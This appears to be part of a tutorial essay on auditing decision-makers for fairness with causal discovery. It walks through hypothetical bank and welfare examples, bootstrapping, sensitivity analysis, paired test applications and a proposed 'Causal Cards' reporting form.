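*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines bail decisions without using causal discovery. For each judge, it lists all the simple decision trees that fit the court data almost as well as the best one. It finds some decisions that no reasonable rule of this kind can reproduce, and suggests that the reasons could include missing or incorrect data, personal bias, corruption and randomness.

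In some cases the reason is recorded on the judge's form. One defendant who had missed a court date told the judge they had been in custody elsewhere, but the dataset had no column for that explanation.

Such a gap can mislead a discovery algorithm, because being in custody elsewhere also causes people to miss court. If a file records missed court dates but not custody, and judges excuse these absences, custody is a hidden common cause of the absence and the release. PC would then understate how much missed court dates hurt a defendant's chance of release, and a defendant who simply forgot to appear could be misled about how much the absence counted.

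## Checking the assumptions and reporting the result

An analyst can check some assumptions against the records and others by finding out how the decider worked. Some remain open after both. For the loan file, they divide roughly like this:

| How to settle it | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Tests on the records | No column is an exact function of others; the independence test or score suits the data; the graph does not depend on a few rows |
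| Knowledge of the process | The order of events; what the decider saw; who got into the file; whether one rule applied throughout; whether applicants competed for places |
| Neither | Nothing unrecorded affects both group and income; effects among the applicants' own characteristics do not cancel; what a particular applicant would have earned in the other group |

The tests in the first row can show that an assumption is false, but passing them does not prove it true. For example, some failures of faithfulness leave no trace in the records, so the tests miss them.

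### Documents and time order

The most useful document is usually a list of what the decider saw. If the bank's software reads only income and debt, an applicant's unrecorded job can affect approval only through those two fields. Income and approval therefore have no hidden common cause, which an analyst could not establish from the income, debt and approval columns alone. The list also shows whether the income in the auditor's file is the figure the bank used. The list is less complete for a loan officer who met the applicant, and it does not show which items the officer considered.

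Time order is easier to establish, but a wrong constraint can make the result much worse. *Robust Causal Discovery Under Imperfect Structural Constraints* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods perform substantially worse when some constraints are wrong and nobody knows which. Experts can also introduce wrong constraints. In simulations by Tench and Demeester, consulting an expert improved the combined graph only if the expert was right more often than chance.

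Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, measured how much constraints matter. They simulated a protected attribute and two features, and trained a classifier on the features. Then they took 100 random resamples of the training data, ran a score-based search on each, and listed every graph in each resulting equivalence class. For each graph, they worked out how a person's features would change if the attribute changed, and gave the new features to the classifier. These are the shares of people whose negative prediction became positive:

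| Constraint on the search | Average over graphs | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0–68% |
| The attribute comes before both features | 59.5% | 50–71% |
| No arrow from the attribute to the first feature | 0.3% | 0–5% |

The last two ranges both look precise, but they do not overlap, so at least one is wrong. A narrow range shows that the graphs give similar results once the constraint is imposed, but it is not evidence that the constraint is correct.

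In the Adult data, adding a time order made the search results less certain. Without it, the algorithm had assigned high confidence to arrows that the time order ruled out. An auditor should still prefer the less certain result, because age and sex come before occupation.

### Resampling the records

Bootstrapping means drawing rows at random from the file, with replacement, and running the search again. The share of runs in which an edge appears, *p*, is a measure of its stability. Valério and colleagues turn it into an entropy, which in bits is

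*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

An edge's entropy is 0 if it appears in all or none of the graphs, 0.47 if it appears in 90% of them, and 1 if it appears in half.

Resampling the data is a good way to find results that depend on a few rows. In resamples of the 200 records from the second bank, the test for direct discrimination among high earners would be significant a little over half the time at α = 0.05 and about 30% of the time at α = 0.01. An auditor who saw those figures would know not to rely on the graph produced at either threshold.

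But a result can be stable across resamples and still be wrong. For the third bank, which equalised its approval rates, PC at α = 0.01 would delete the link between group and approval in about 99 of every 100 resamples, even though the bank does use group membership. Resampling reveals errors due to sampling variation, but this error comes from the bank's policy, which is the same in every resample.

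The COMPAS results have a similar weakness. Valério and colleagues placed race, age and sex first and allowed no links among them. They found that one classifier would change 28.8% of its "will not reoffend" predictions for white defendants if those defendants were black, with a 95% range across graphs of 28.8% to 28.8%. But everyone in the data had been arrested, and the search assumes no selection bias, so the range excludes any error from selection.

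Edge frequencies can also mislead when the search leaves a link undirected. If every resample of the loan file returns *G* — *I* → *A* ← *D*, each class contains two graphs, and the arrow runs from group to income in one of them. Counting graphs therefore gives that arrow a frequency of 50%, which is not the probability that group affects income.

### Leaving out columns

An analyst can also rerun the search with some columns missing and check whether the resulting graphs are compatible. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) proposes this test for when the true graph is unknown. If an algorithm's assumptions hold for every set of columns used, its graphs must be compatible given enough data. If they are not, either an assumption is false or the sample is too small.

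This can expose the lender that equalised its scores. When the file includes the affordability rating *R*, PC returns the chain *G* — *I* — *R* — *S*. If the auditor removes income and runs PC again, group and score are still independent, so PC returns *G* → *R* ← *S*. This second graph, in which both group and score affect the rating, conflicts with the first. If the score affects the rating, the chain must run *S* → *R* → *I* → *G* because it contains no colliders, so group cannot affect the rating. Bootstrapping would not reveal the problem, because the effects cancel in almost every resample.

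Without the rating column, the lender's data passes the check even though PC's graph is false. Only group, income and score remain, and PC's results on each pair of these columns agree with its graph of all three.

Faller and colleagues tested the idea on 100 simulated datasets, using an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. The algorithm's assumptions held, but many of its graphs still conflicted, presumably because the samples were finite. Datasets with more conflicts tended to have more errors in the full graph (a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the number of links in the true graph). When the researchers used the number of conflicts to choose between two settings of the algorithm, the chosen setting was at least as good as the other for 72% of datasets.

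An algorithm can also pass the check with uninformative graphs. In Faller and colleagues' example, the algorithm orders the columns by a simple rule, draws every arrow that order allows, and adds a possible hidden common cause for every pair. Its graphs always agree, but no one can calculate any variable's effect from them. Faller and colleagues give no threshold for how much conflict is too much. With PC, removing a common cause of two other columns breaks causal sufficiency, which can create a conflict by itself.

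### An effect for every equivalent graph

When the search leaves some links undirected, the analyst can calculate the effect under each graph in the class and report all the answers. *Local Causal Discovery for Estimating Causal Effects* (Gupta, Childers and Lipton, 2023) describes a shortcut from an earlier method, IDA. The analyst needs only the possible sets of direct causes of the variable whose effect is in question, and adjusts for each set in turn.

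In the loan file, income either has group as a direct cause or has none. Here are the effects on approval, in percentage points:

| Effect | If group affects income | If income affects group |
|---|---|---|
| First bank: high income instead of low | +40 | +40 |
| First bank: group 2 instead of group 1 | −8 | 0 |
| Second bank: group 2 instead of group 1 | −16 | −10 |

An auditor can report the effect of income without settling the direction of the link. The auditor can also report that belonging to group 2 lowers the chance of approval at the second bank, but not by how much. At the first bank, the auditor cannot say whether group membership has any effect. Averaging the two answers would give −4 points, which neither graph supports.

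The range can be narrow and wrong if faithfulness fails. PC's false graph for the third bank has no equivalents, so the range contains only one answer, that income has no effect on approval. In fact, high-income applicants have a 27% or 40% chance of approval, depending on their group, and low-income applicants have none. Gupta and colleagues compare two search methods that rely on different parts of the faithfulness assumption. An analyst who trusts that at least one of them is right can report a more conservative range that allows for both.

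For larger graphs, listing every member of the class can take too long. Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, avoid this by sorting the other variables into those that the protected attribute definitely affects, possibly affects or definitely does not affect. If a person's description includes three possibly affected features, there are only 2³ = 8 combinations to consider, however many graphs the class contains.

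In a simulation with 20 variables, Su and colleagues estimated how much a different value of the attribute would change the prediction for four kinds of people. All four ranges contained the true value, but three also contained zero. For one kind of person, the true effect was 0.211 and the range ran from −0.023 to 0.232, so an auditor could not have told whether the attribute mattered. For Adult and COMPAS, they drew the "true" graph at random from the class that PC had learned, so their results on these datasets are not evidence that the class itself was right.

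These ranges leave out uncertainty about the equations, because Valério and colleagues fit linear equations to each graph and treat them as exact. But the two rules for group 2's incomes fit the same graph and records, and one implies that 40 refused applicants would have got the loan if they had been in the other group, while the other implies 120.

Another approach is to estimate a less detailed graph. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, uses a partly known graph over clusters of variables, which is much easier to estimate than a graph over individual variables. However, if income and debt were in the same cluster, an applicant could not learn from the graph which of them to change.

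### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption that there is no hidden common cause with a limit on how strong one could be. In a simple version, the strength Γ is the largest factor by which knowing the hidden variable could change the odds of having the supposed cause. If Γ = 1, knowing the hidden variable doesn't change those odds.

The welfare office pays 50% of applicants with a doctor's letter and 17% of those without. If no hidden cause affects both letters and payments, giving letters to the applicants without one would raise their payment rate to 50%. But people whom the office would pay if they had a letter may be rarer in this group. A hidden cause of strength Γ can make them rarer by at most a factor of Γ, so the group's payment rate with letters could be as low as 50%/Γ. The same reasoning for people whom the office would not pay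 even with a letter gives the upper limit.

| Γ | Payment rate if they had a letter | Effect of the letter (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +33 |
| 2 | 25% to 75% | +8 to +58 |
| 3 | 17% to 83% | 0 to +67 |

A hidden cause could therefore explain the whole difference only if it changed the odds of having a letter at least threefold. Whether such a cause is plausible is a matter of judgement, but recorded variables can help. Having a regular doctor triples the odds, from 1:3 overall to 1:1, so a hidden cause that strong is not far-fetched. The two offices described earlier have identical tables, but the first had a hidden cause at least that strong and the second had none.

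Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, extend this approach to direct and indirect effects and to associations that come from common causes. They suggest setting the limit by comparison with recorded variables, or raising it until the range includes zero and reporting the limit at which it does. In their credit example, the protected attribute is being an immigrant worker. Race influences both immigrant-worker status and credit history, but it is missing from the data because many countries forbid lenders to record it. Schröder and colleagues take the rest of the graph as given, so if a discovery algorithm supplied it, their range does not account for the algorithm's mistakes.

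Other flaws in the data can be just as damaging. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) studied three in 14 standard datasets: outcomes that only stand in for what matters, selection, and the effects of the same firm's other policies, such as a bank's interest rates affecting who repays. Every dataset had at least one of these flaws. They also tested a classifier trained on the Adult dataset to have equal error rates for both groups, allowing up to 5% of the outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. In the worst case, the gap in error rates could then be as large as the measure allows. They recommend starting with an analysis that assumes very little, then adding assumptions one at a time to see which produces the result.

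### Testing the decider directly

An experiment can replace causal discovery when the question is how a decider responds to something the experimenter can change. Suppose an auditor sends the second bank ten pairs of applications with high income and low debt, identical except for the applicant's group. The bank approves all ten applications from group 1 and approves each application from group 2 with probability 1/2. The chance that it approves all twenty, so that the audit misses the discrimination, is 1 in 1,024. By comparison, PC at α = 0.01 missed the same discrimination in 200 real records.

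Paired applications would also expose the third bank, because they compare equally qualified people, whose chances of approval differ even though the overall approval rates are the same.

The measured gap depends on the choice of applications. Ten pairs with low incomes would show no difference at the second bank, because it would refuse all of them. Qualified pairs show a gap of 50 points, but only 24% of group 1 and 16% of group 2 are qualified. Multiplying the gap by these shares gives the 12 and 8 points of direct discrimination that the two auditors found earlier. An auditor therefore needs the records as well as the experiment to say how much discrimination affects real applicants.

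Records can also help the auditor plan the experiment. Tench and Demeester call randomised trials the gold standard and suggest using causal discovery to decide which trials to run. Software with 20 yes-or-no fields can receive over a million different applications. If a search of its past decisions suggests that four fields matter, the auditor can start with the 16 combinations of those four and then spot-check the other fields.

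Test applications cannot explain outcomes that depend on the applicants' lives or on past decisions, such as the first bank's 8-point gap or a refusal under a policy that has since changed. An auditor also cannot send fictitious cases to some deciders, such as judges.

An auditor can also combine queries with a causal graph. In an example from Valério and colleagues, a tax authority's model predicts fraud from income, and being an immigrant lowers income by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. Changing only his nationality cannot change the prediction, because the model does not use nationality. To find out what the model would have predicted if Bob had been an immigrant, the auditor must enter an income of 0.7. The auditor can observe the model's prediction for that income directly, but the 0.7 is calculated from the assumed graph and equation.

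### Causal Cards

Zanna and colleagues, whose comparison of three algorithms on Adult came up earlier, are mainly concerned with what happens to such results afterwards. Qualifications can easily drop out by the time a finding reaches a compliance report. In October 2026 they proposed *Causal Cards*, a short form to accompany any causal claim about fairness. It has six fields:

- **Decision context and fairness claim**: the setting, the population, the intended use and the exact claim.
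- **Causal representation**: the graph or graphs, and whether they came from experts or data.
- **Consequential assumptions and omissions**: whatever would change the conclusion if it were different.
- **Stability and contestability**: whether the finding survives under plausible alternatives.
- **Epistemic status**: stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved.
- **Governance response**: what the institution will do as a result.

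The status applies to one claim rather than to a whole graph. No numerical threshold separates the categories, and they can blur in practice. For example, Zanna and colleagues' own card for Adult has the status "assumption-sensitive / unresolved". A completed card can also leave out an assumption that matters. The Adult card lists missing factors such as inherited wealth and discrimination, but not the rule that the data include only people who worked more than zero hours.

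A more basic objection is that the cards may not change what institutions do, which Zanna and colleagues have not tested. They recognise that an institution can play down uncertainty when it wants approval for a system, and emphasise it when it wants to put off fixing one. Regoli and colleagues discuss a related risk called "fairwashing", in which a firm picks whichever method makes its system look ethical. A bank that fills in its own card can do this by choosing which alternative graphs count as plausible. I think the cards would help most if someone outside the bank could add alternatives and rerun the analysis.

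Here is a card for the first bank, as an auditor might write it with only the 1,000 records:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision context and fairness claim | Loan approvals for 1,000 applicants. Claim: the bank treats applicants with the same income and debt alike, whatever their group. |
| Causal representation | PC and GES both return *G* — *I* → *A* ← *D*. Time order directs the first link from group to income. |
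| Consequential assumptions and omissions | The bank used the income and debt figures in this file. No unrecorded strength of one group's applicants offsets unequal treatment. People who never applied are missing. |
| Stability and contestability | Neither equivalent graph links group directly to approval. If 20% of the income figures were wrong, the same bank would seem to favour group 1 by about 5 points. |
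| Epistemic status | Assumption-sensitive |
| Governance response | Do not certify the bank yet. Find out which fields its software reads, and send test applications. |

If the bank's documents then show that the software reads only income and debt, the claim becomes stable, and the evidence for it no longer depends on PC or GES.

Each additional claim about the same bank needs its own card. The claim that belonging to group 2 lowers the chance of approval by 8 points is unresolved if income might affect group, and more secure if it cannot. The auditor can rule out an effect of income on group when group is fixed at birth. But if group is self-reported race, the census evidence described earlier makes that effect a plausible alternative, and omitting it from the card would make the claim look more stable than it is.
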